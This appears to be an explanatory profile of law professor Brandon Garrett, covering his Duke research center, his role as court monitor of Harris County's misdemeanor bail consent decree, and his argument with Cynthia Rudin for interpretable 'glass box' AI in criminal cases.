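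The center works on the accuracy of evidence, the fairness of outcomes in criminal cases, and mental and behavioral health. Garrett's earlier books had covered the first two, but the third was largely new to him. In the Charles Koch Foundation's *Justice Is in His DNA* (2019), he said that everything in criminal justice "touches on behavior" and that he needed colleagues who could analyze it. For example, a trial transcript can show that an expert overstated a match, but finding out whether jurors believed it takes an experiment. The center's researchers therefore work with faculty from law, medicine, public policy and the arts and sciences, and dozens of students join them each year. Garrett has written about eyewitnesses with the psychologist Chad Dodson and the statistician Karen Kafadar, and about drug treatment courts with the psychiatrist Marvin Swartz.

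The Charles Koch Foundation gave the center a grant of either $4.7 million or $4.8 million, depending on the report. Wilson later gave a second $5 million, according to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Wilson Center at Duke Law receives $5 million gift*. Garrett's curriculum vitae lists $15 million in total support from Wilson, $5 million more than the two gifts combined. The $10 million figure is better documented, because Duke's list of his recent grants shows two Wilson Foundation awards, for 2020 to 2027 and 2025 to 2031. The NC Policy Collaboratory, a state research body, is paying for a study of involuntary psychiatric commitment in 2026 and 2027.

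Charles Koch made his fortune at Koch Industries, one of the country's largest private companies, so his foundation's grant to a scholar of corporate crime raises a fair question about independence. Garrett continued to work on corporate crime at Duke, including in his 2019 article and his Senate testimony. This offers some reassurance about his own work, but we can't tell from it which projects the center would have chosen with other funding.

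In an early project, Garrett and William Crozier, a psychologist, studied North Carolina's practice of suspending the licenses of drivers who miss a court date over a traffic ticket or do not pay the fine. They found that one in seven adults in the state, more than a million people, had a suspended license. Suspensions fell disproportionately on people with low incomes and people of color. Someone who loses a license over an unpaid fine may also lose their job, which makes the fine harder to pay. Two women told Garrett that they had to drive to work and take their children to school, and that they feared a police stop on every trip.

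Garrett and Crozier published their research on driver's license suspensions as *Driven to Failure* in 2020, and the center put suspension data in an interactive online database. With Karima Modjadidi, they also surveyed people with and without experience of suspension about their views of the practice. The number of suspensions shows the scale of the problem, but the disparities could arise at several points, such as whom the police stop, who can afford the fine and who can take a day off for court.

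A policy result is much harder to trace. The Wilson Center lists the database among its achievements but does not name a law or court rule that changed because of it. To demonstrate an effect, someone would have to show that suspensions fell after the research came out and that they would not have fallen anyway. The center has produced more than 100 articles, reports and court briefs, including evaluations of programs that steer people arrested for drug use away from prosecution, but that count is little evidence of whether the work changed the outcome of anyone's case.

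### How bail worked in Harris County

Garrett's work in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, concerns a reform that he did not start but whose results are much easier to measure. Under a cash bail system, a magistrate sets an amount that an arrested person must post to go home until the case ends. Most people who lack the money can pay a bail bondsman a fee of around 10% to post it for them. Those who cannot afford the fee stay in jail.

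*In a Cash Bail System, Justice Depends on Your Bank Account* (Thomas, 2026) is a defense lawyer's account of a client in a small Texas county that still works this way. The client has a severe intellectual disability and cannot speak. A magistrate set bond at $10,000 on a nonviolent misdemeanor charge, and the man stayed in jail because he had no income. A doctor had found him incompetent in an earlier case before the same court, but nobody passed the report to his lawyer. The prosecutor dropped the charge once he heard about the finding. Thomas writes that the fastest way out of jail for people who cannot pay is to plead guilty.

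In 2016 Maranda Lynn ODonnell filed a class action against Harris County over the same practice. The county jailed about 40% of people arrested for misdemeanors until their cases ended, solely because they could not pay bail, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Memorandum and Opinion* (2025). Two people facing the same minor charge could therefore be treated differently because one had money, which the plaintiffs argued violated equal protection and due process. Judge Lee Rosenthal held an eight-day hearing in 2017, found that the plaintiffs would probably win and ordered changes. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, upheld most of her reasoning but narrowed the order.

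In November 2018, voters removed the county's misdemeanor judges. Their replacements dropped the pending appeal and negotiated a settlement, which Rosenthal approved as a consent decree on November 21, 2019.

A consent decree is a lawsuit settlement that the parties write and a judge approves, which makes it enforceable as a court order. This one has no end date. It requires the county to promptly release most people arrested for misdemeanors on a "general order bond", which they do not have to pay for in advance. The exceptions are cases that may endanger the public, such as family violence, repeated drunk driving and violations of an earlier bond. In those cases a magistrate holds a hearing within 48 hours, with a defense lawyer present, and can require cash only after finding clear and convincing evidence that no milder condition would be enough.

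### What the monitor does

Rosenthal appointed Garrett as monitor in March 2020, with Sandra Guerra Thompson of the University of Houston as his deputy and a research team from Texas A&M University. They are independent of both sides and report to the judge, the only person who can enforce the decree. For the first three years they had to review the county's compliance every six months, according to the *Notice of Filing of First Six Month Report*. They watch videos of bail hearings, read magistrates' rulings, analyze court data and hold public meetings.

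They also advise on proposed changes. In 2025 four of the county's sixteen misdemeanor judges wanted to abolish the general order bond and have a magistrate review every case. Garrett and Thompson replied that four judges could not rewrite the rules without their colleagues. They added that the plan would affect almost 28,000 cases a year and left out Texas law's requirement that nobody be held for more than 48 hours without a hearing on whether there was probable cause for the arrest.

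The latest full set of results comes from Garrett, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Pretrial Reform in Harris County*, the team's ninth report.

| Misdemeanor cases | 2015 | Recent years |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant released before trial | about 50% | about 80% |
| Defendant held for two days or less | about 75% | about 84% |
| Bond failed within a year | 17% | 25% |
| Case ended in conviction | 60% | 21% |
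| Defendant faced a new criminal case within a year | about 23% | about 23% |

In 2015 the county released 55% of white defendants and 39% of Black defendants before trial, but since 2019 there has been very little difference between the two rates. More than 60% of people arrested for misdemeanors are now released on a general order bond.

Much of this change happened before Garrett arrived. The release rate reached 68% in 2017, the year of Rosenthal's first order, and 85% in 2019, by which time the conviction rate had fallen to 27%. The lawsuit, the election and the judges' new rules account for that change. At most, Garrett's monitoring helped keep it in place and measured it.

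The figures on reoffending matter most to the political argument. The county released many more people, but the share who faced a new case within a year stayed flat. After adjusting for differences between cases, Garrett and colleagues found that the reforms were associated with a 5% fall in the share of arrests followed by new charges within three years and a 12% fall in the average number of rearrests. The flat one-year rate is solid evidence against a large rise in crime by released defendants. The adjusted results are less secure, because statistical adjustment can only account for recorded differences, and police and prosecutors may have changed whom they arrested and charged over the same period.

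The rise in failed bonds is a real drawback, though it results partly from releasing more people under the reform, since people held in jail cannot miss court. The rate peaked at 30% in 2018 and has since fallen. Garrett and colleagues attribute part of the fall in convictions to defendants no longer pleading guilty to get out of jail. A skeptic could answer that some guilty people now escape punishment. Court data cannot settle this question because they do not record who was guilty.

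The team also estimates that the reforms cut the total cost of a comparable misdemeanor case by a third, or $1,191. The county and defendants saved $1,735 per case, mainly on jail, bail hearings and punishment, but the county spent $544 more on courts and lawyers. About 60% of the net saving went to the county and the rest to defendants.

Garrett and Thompson are invested in the subject. They published *Advancing Social and Racial Justice Through Bail Reform* in 2020, and their team produced the figures that Rosenthal later cited as proof of the decree's success. But they have also criticized the county sharply, reporting in 2026 that some magistrates had refused to follow the decree, citing new state laws, and that people entitled to automatic release could wait 24 hours or more. The Harris County Public Defender's Office says in *On the U.S. District Court Decision* (2026) that it represents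 everyone at the first hearing after arrest. Yet Garrett and colleagues found that virtually everyone still had no lawyer at the next stage, arraignment before a judge. After six years the county had no system of its own for catching violations, although it planned to hire lawyers who could do this.

### The fight to end the decree

Opponents say that the decree endangers the public and that federal judges should not run state courts. Jared Woodfill, a lawyer, made both arguments in KTRH's *Harris County Misdemeanor Suspects Could Soon Be Held On Bond Again* (2026) and cited a 2021 report from the district attorney's office as evidence of more crime. The Houston radio station also wrongly reported that the decree requires the release of misdemeanor suspects without any bond. In 2025, 23% of misdemeanor cases fell into the categories that the decree excludes from automatic release. The flat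 reoffending rate also weakens the public safety argument. Katharina Dechert, who works with immigrant survivors of domestic violence, told the monitors that conditions such as protective orders protect survivors better than a cash bond does.

The argument about federal power has a stronger legal basis. In 2023, the full Fifth Circuit applied *Younger* abstention, a doctrine that largely bars federal courts from interfering in pending state criminal cases, to a similar lawsuit from Dallas. The court said the Harris County case should not have been in federal court either. If that is right, a court could end the decree even if every number in Garrett's reports is correct.

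In August 2025, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton asked Rosenthal to end the decree. She let him argue that it conflicted with two new state laws, but ruled that he had waited too long to argue for abstention. Four of the misdemeanor judges then argued for abstention themselves, while the other twelve supported the decree. The four also subpoenaed the monitors.

Rosenthal planned a hearing for November 16, 2026, after that month's judicial elections. In the Fifth Circuit's *In re Honorable Paula Goodhart* (2026), two of three judges ordered her to decide the abstention question well before the elections, reasoning that elected officials cannot bind their successors forever. The third, Stephen Higginson, objected that an appeals court should not set a trial judge's calendar. In *Corrected Emergency Application*, the plaintiffs' lawyers, Fife, Karakatsanis, Rossi and colleagues (2026), asked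 the Supreme Court to block the order, arguing that the judges who signed the decree had given up the abstention defense and that their successors were bound by that choice.

On October 5, 2026, Rosenthal refused to end the decree because the requests came years after the Dallas ruling and so were not "within a reasonable time", Nguyen (2026) reported in *Harris County's cashless bail policy for misdemeanors upheld*. The decree remains in force at the end of 2026, but its future is uncertain. Any appeal would go to the Fifth Circuit, which has already said that the case did not belong in federal court. Paxton also relied on a 2021 law that requires cash bail for people accused of violent crimes and a 2025 law that limits who can get cheap or cashless release. His office is passing to a Democrat, Nguyen (2026) reported in *DOJ plans to take over Texas' Planned Parenthood lawsuit*. His successor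 may not pursue the challenge, but the four judges can continue without the state. Garrett's seven-year term as monitor ends in 2027, and unless the county builds its own system for catching violations, the decree could then remain in force with no one checking compliance.

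## How did he come to write on algorithms and AI, and what does he argue?

Garrett came to AI through risk assessments, which are scores or categories that estimate how likely a person is to reoffend or miss court. They date back to at least 1928, and many are short worksheets that a court official can fill in by hand. Garrett published a ten-page essay, *Big Data and Due Process*, in 2014, but his main early studies in this field examined how Virginia's judges used risk scores at sentencing.

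### Risk scores in Virginia

In the 1990s Virginia lengthened prison terms for violent crimes and needed more prison space as a result. The legislature asked a new sentencing commission for a tool to identify people convicted of drug and property crimes who were unlikely to reoffend, so that judges could give them treatment or probation instead of prison. The goal was to divert the lowest-risk 25% of those bound for prison, according to *Assessing Risk*, an article in *Judicature*.

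Judges were free to ignore the score. Garrett worked on the subject with John Monahan, a psychologist on Virginia's law faculty, and reported that the tool had failed to divert thousands of "low risk" people, according to the Associated Press' *Reports* (2018). *Judicial Appraisals of Risk Assessment in Sentencing*, a survey by Monahan, Metz and Garrett (2018), suggests why. A strong majority of Virginia judges agreed that sentences should account for the risk of reoffending, but a strong majority also called the local alternatives to prison inadequate at best. Most opposed having to give a written reason for imposing an ordinary sentence on a low-risk person.

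A separate report for the American Constitution Society (2018) found the same problem in two states. The tools recommended less incarceration for many defendants but barely changed what judges did, and judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. In *Judging Risk* (2020), Garrett and Monahan argued that the debate over risk scores focuses on whether the scores are valid and unbiased and neglects how judges use them. An accurate score doesn't help a defendant if the judge disregards it or has no treatment program to offer.

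### Black boxes and glass boxes

Garrett's 2020 piece *Justice in Forensic Algorithms* shares its title with a bill in the House of Representatives. The bill would have stopped companies from using trade secrecy to withhold algorithms from criminal defendants, and a federal standards agency would have tested the software. Congress had not passed it by 2024.

His main collaborator on AI has been Cynthia Rudin, a Duke computer scientist who designs models that people can understand. When the White House asked for comments on an "AI Bill of Rights" in October 2021, Garrett and Rudin replied in *Letter to White House* that "nothing will be lost" by requiring transparency in criminal cases. They made the scientific argument in *Interpretable algorithmic forensics* (2023) and the full legal argument in *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024).

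Garrett and Rudin call a system a black box if its workings are too complex for people to follow or its owner keeps them secret. A glass box, which they also call "interpretable" AI, shows which facts it used, how much each one counted and how it combined them. Publishing a system's formula lets outsiders test it, but the formula may still be too complicated to understand.

They are more critical of "explainable" AI, which keeps the black box and uses a second method to estimate afterward why it gave its answer. Garrett's slides for defense lawyers, *AI, Due Process, and Scientific Evidence* (2025), illustrate the problem with a photograph of a husky. One heat map highlights the parts of the image behind the answer "husky", and another highlights those behind the answer "flute". Such maps often look alike whether the answer is right or wrong.

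### The case against secrecy

Garrett and Rudin start with the poor quality of criminal records. Virginia's sentencing commission noted in 2021 that the defendant's race was missing from 35% of the cases it examined, and the name of the drug from 49% of drug cases. Police officers often write up their notes hours later, and courts and police forces may not share updates. Officials can also choose the wrong tool. Broward County, Florida, apparently spent years using a score designed for parole to make pretrial decisions.

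People can correct such mistakes only if they can see them. Suppose a county uses the invented score below and rates anyone with four or more points as high risk. A defendant is 21 and has no convictions, but a clerk has attached another man's record to his file.

| Item | Possible points | With the wrong record | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 23 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Another charge pending | 3 | 0 | 0 |
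| Earlier violent conviction | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 4 (high risk) | 2 (low risk) |

His lawyer sees two points for a violent conviction, asks him about it and has the record corrected. If the software had printed only "high risk", neither of them would have known what to check. A list of the facts used would have exposed the error, but the lawyer needs the points to show that the error changed the result.

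Garrett and Rudin call the usual defense of black boxes, that they predict better, a myth. Their best example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score with a secret formula that can use up to 137 pieces of information. Rudin and other researchers matched its accuracy with a rule short enough to memorize. The rule predicts a new arrest within two years for anyone with more than three prior crimes, any male aged 18 to 20, and anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior crimes. Garrett and Rudin suggest that simple rules do so well because rearrest depends heavily on chance, so many different formulas predict it about equally well and at least one is likely to be simple.

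Garrett and Rudin also claim that black box AI performs "predictably worse" in criminal justice, but the evidence for this is weaker. Most of the comparisons they cite found black box and interpretable models equally accurate. In one study, interpretable models from Rudin's group beat COMPAS, but they also beat the Public Safety Assessment, a simple public worksheet, so openness alone can't explain the improvement. Black boxes would do worse in practice if glass boxes helped lawyers and judges catch many errors they would otherwise miss, but Garrett and Rudin give no figures for how often this happens.

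They argue that if secrecy does not make a system more accurate, the government should have to justify keeping it secret. They would allow exceptions, such as for national security or a new system with a proven and substantial advantage, but independent researchers would still have to examine the system.

### Three legal grounds

Garrett and Rudin find support for a right to glass box AI in three parts of existing law. One is the right to a fair trial, which under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) requires prosecutors to disclose evidence that helps the defense, including anything that undermines their own witnesses. Defendants also have the right to a competent lawyer and to question the witnesses against them. Questioning an expert achieves little if the expert does not know how the software reached its answer.

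The second ground is equal protection. Defendants who allege racial discrimination must prove that the government intended it, not just that results were unequal, which is nearly impossible if they cannot find out whether a formula uses race. Garrett and Rudin admit that courts have not been receptive to such claims, and they put more hope in legislation.

The law of expert evidence offers a more practical route, because it already puts the burden on the side that calls the expert. Prosecutors who call an expert must show that the expert used a reliable method and applied it reliably in the case at hand. A system that works well on average may still have failed on the sample in that case.

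All three grounds are weakest at the stages where officials use much of this technology. Due process is less demanding during investigations, at bail hearings and at sentencing, where the rules of evidence also do not apply. Police who treat a face match as a lead may never present it in court. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS at sentencing as long as they received written warnings about its limits. Garrett and Rudin therefore also want statutes that require interpretable AI. No American law did so when they wrote. Washington State's detailed law on face recognition, for example, requires agencies to disclose its use to defendants but allows black-box systems.

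### What disclosure revealed in New York

The best-known disputes are about software for DNA mixtures. When several people have touched a gun, for example, the software estimates how much more probable the mixed DNA is if the suspect contributed to it than if they didn't. New York City's medical examiner wrote its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool, and refused to share the code. In one case prosecutors wanted to tell jurors that a mixture was 972,000 times more probable if it came from the defendant and two strangers than if it came from three strangers. The judge excluded the result in 2015 and called the program a "black box".

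A federal judge ordered the city to disclose the code in 2016. Experts then found serious flaws, including in how the program grouped people by race, and the city stopped using it. Other New York judges had already admitted its results.

Courts elsewhere have protected similar software. In *Commonwealth v. Foley* (2012), a Pennsylvania appeals court refused to let independent scientists review a commercial program, reasoning that the company could not sell it if it were available for free. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court acknowledged that a developer had helped run many of the studies that validated its own product, but accepted the evidence as reliable. Both courts treated secrecy as a condition of having the software. A New Jersey court found a better solution in 2021, when it ordered that defense experts be given access to a company's code under a protective order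 that kept the code from becoming public.

The New York program supports the case for disclosure more than the case for interpretability. Garrett and Rudin acknowledge that the city had withheld the code, not designed the program to be incomprehensible, and that experts found the flaws once they could read the code. None of the rulings they cite requires the government to use an interpretable system. Garrett and Rudin answer that code alone does not show a defense lawyer how a program reached its result in a particular case.

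### Does the argument extend to faces?

Many scholars think that interpretability can make algorithms perform worse. Garrett and Rudin quote the law professor Ashley Deeks, who wrote that making an algorithm explainable "may result in a decrease in its accuracy", and others who warned that requiring explainability could push designers toward simpler but worse systems. In *Position*, a 2025 conference paper, Rane is also less optimistic than Garrett and Rudin about the science, describing a "current lack of technical answers" about how to interpret AI decisions.

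Which side is right depends on the type of data. Risk scores use tables of facts such as age and number of convictions, and there is good evidence against a trade-off for this kind of data. But government agencies develop most of these tools, and Garrett and Rudin report that the vast majority are already open, so their evidence on accuracy is strongest for the tools that are least often secret.

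Most face recognition systems, by contrast, are black boxes, and Garrett and Rudin concede that neural networks, which pass data through many layers of calculation, are the best technique for images, sound and large bodies of text. They point to a 2019 study in which an interpretable network identified birds as accurately as black boxes did. It showed the basis for each identification by matching parts of a new picture, such as a woodpecker's red cap, to parts of pictures it had learned from. Image systems can therefore be interpretable, but sorting birds into species is a different task from finding one stranger among millions of photographs. Garrett and Rudin cite no interpretable face search that performs as well as the leading products.

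Seeing a system's reasons might also help less when the system matches faces than when it relies on past convictions. A lawyer can check a client's criminal record, but people are poor at judging whether two photographs show the same stranger. In Reason's *System Errors and Due Process*, Garrett noted that participants in one study made errors half the time even with high-quality passport photos.

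The case for disclosure is still strong, because face recognition makes mistakes. In 2019 federal scientists tested 189 algorithms and found that some misidentified Black faces up to a hundred times more often than white ones. Francisco Arteaga became a robbery suspect in New Jersey after a face recognition system matched him to surveillance footage. In 2023 an appeals court ruled that he was entitled to details of the system's design, its operation and the database it had searched. But he had already spent years in jail awaiting trial, and he took a plea deal because, he said, he had to get home to his children.

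### Due process and testing

Garrett placed AI in a wider argument about threats to due process in *Defending Due Process* (Polity Press, 2025). Slaw's *Due Process and the Rule of Law Under Attack* (2025) lists the three threats he identifies. The first is that judges have followed the Supreme Court in placing less value on fair procedure. The second is that automated systems let governments quickly affect the rights of millions of people, and judges may trust these systems without understanding them. The third is that political polarization leads people to believe their opponents do not deserve fairness.

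Due process generally requires the government to tell people why it is acting against them and give them a chance to respond. Garrett applies this to public benefits as well as criminal cases. Someone who loses health coverage because of an algorithm cannot contest the decision without knowing what the algorithm relied on. This argument holds even if the black box is more accurate, so it applies better to face recognition than the claim about performance does.

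In Duke Law's *How to Protect Due Process Rights in the Age of AI* (2026), Garrett described a choice between "interpretable, well-tested AI" and black boxes "of uncertain reliability". This leaves out black boxes that independent testers have found reliable. The omission is notable because Garrett wants courts to rely on measured error rates for fingerprint examiners, since nobody can directly observe how an examiner reaches a conclusion. A tested black box would still give a defendant no reasoning to challenge, but it would be much less dangerous than an untested one.

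Testing has become a larger part of his work. In May 2024, Garrett, Carriquiry and colleagues submitted *AI and Criminal Procedure Rights* as advice to the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the Justice Department. The group, which included several statisticians, wanted interpretability and independent testing of both the models and the data behind them. The institute had asked for advice under an executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Garrett and Rudin also wrote a 2024 working paper called *Testing AI*, and in March 2026 they were working on an article about reliability testing.

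The law professor Rebecca Wexler advises regulators of criminal justice AI to require or encourage measures of reliability that judges and other users can understand, rather than set a minimum level of performance. Her advice is compatible with much of what Garrett wants, and his mock-juror experiments on experts who admit they could be wrong offer it some support.

### Do judges behave like algorithms?

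Human judges do not publish the weight they give each fact either. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), including Garrett and Rudin, tried to work out those weights from 22,361 bail decisions that 21 Harris County magistrates made between 2020 and 2025. The data came from the county's ODonnell consent decree. All the cases needed a hearing, at which the magistrate could grant a personal bond, which requires no upfront payment, or demand a secured bond, which does.

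For each magistrate, the researchers used a computer to find small decision trees that predicted the magistrate's rulings. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant is under 25 or has missed court before, that ends in a prediction. Many trees may fit almost equally well, so they collected all the good ones. They set aside every ruling that none of that magistrate's trees predicted correctly, about 18% of the total.

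They read the records of 100 such cases and found an explanation outside the data for each one. Some forms mistakenly had both types of bond ticked. In other cases, the magistrate knew of charges in another county or had heard details of the crime, such as how badly the defendant had beaten someone. With the unexplained rulings removed, decision trees at most five questions deep matched at least 85% of the decisions of 17 magistrates.

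That figure is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers had already removed the rulings that good trees got wrong, so the remaining ones were bound to fit better. Magistrates also refused a personal bond in 82.5% of the original cases, so always predicting refusal would have been right just as often. A fairer measure is balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for grants and refusals and gives the always-refuse rule only 50%. One magistrate's tree scored 93% on this measure and another's 75%, so the trees did find real patterns, but only in the cases that remained.

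The magistrates' patterns also differed. Age mattered for all 21, and the number of previous warrants for 19. Whether the defendant was Black was among the top 15 factors for 12, though this does not show that it caused their decisions or which way it influenced them. For defendants aged 24 or younger, the trees for two magistrates gave opposite results 94% of the time.

Manchanda and colleagues measured consistency by matching similar cases. They report that a magistrate made the same decision in two similar cases about 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time, which they call close to random guessing. Random guessing yields 50% only if grants and refusals are equally common. If magistrates had decided at random but refused 82.5% of the time, any two decisions would have matched about 71% of the time (0.825² + 0.175²). By that standard, 76% is a modest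 result, and 55% is so low that the magistrates must have granted bonds at very different rates, unless the sampling balanced grants and refusals.

The gap between 76% and 55% is more informative than either number and suggests that a defendant's chance of release depends heavily on which magistrate hears the case. Even the gap may be overstated, because the researchers removed the rulings in which magistrates departed from their own patterns. "Similar" also means similar in the recorded data, which include little about how serious an assault was.

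Those missing details also matter to the glass box argument. Magistrates' written notes often contain them, and Garrett and Rudin consider neural networks the best technique for some kinds of data, including text. A black box model given the notes might predict these decisions better than any small tree. Garrett and Rudin's finding that simple models lose no accuracy is based on tables that omit the notes.
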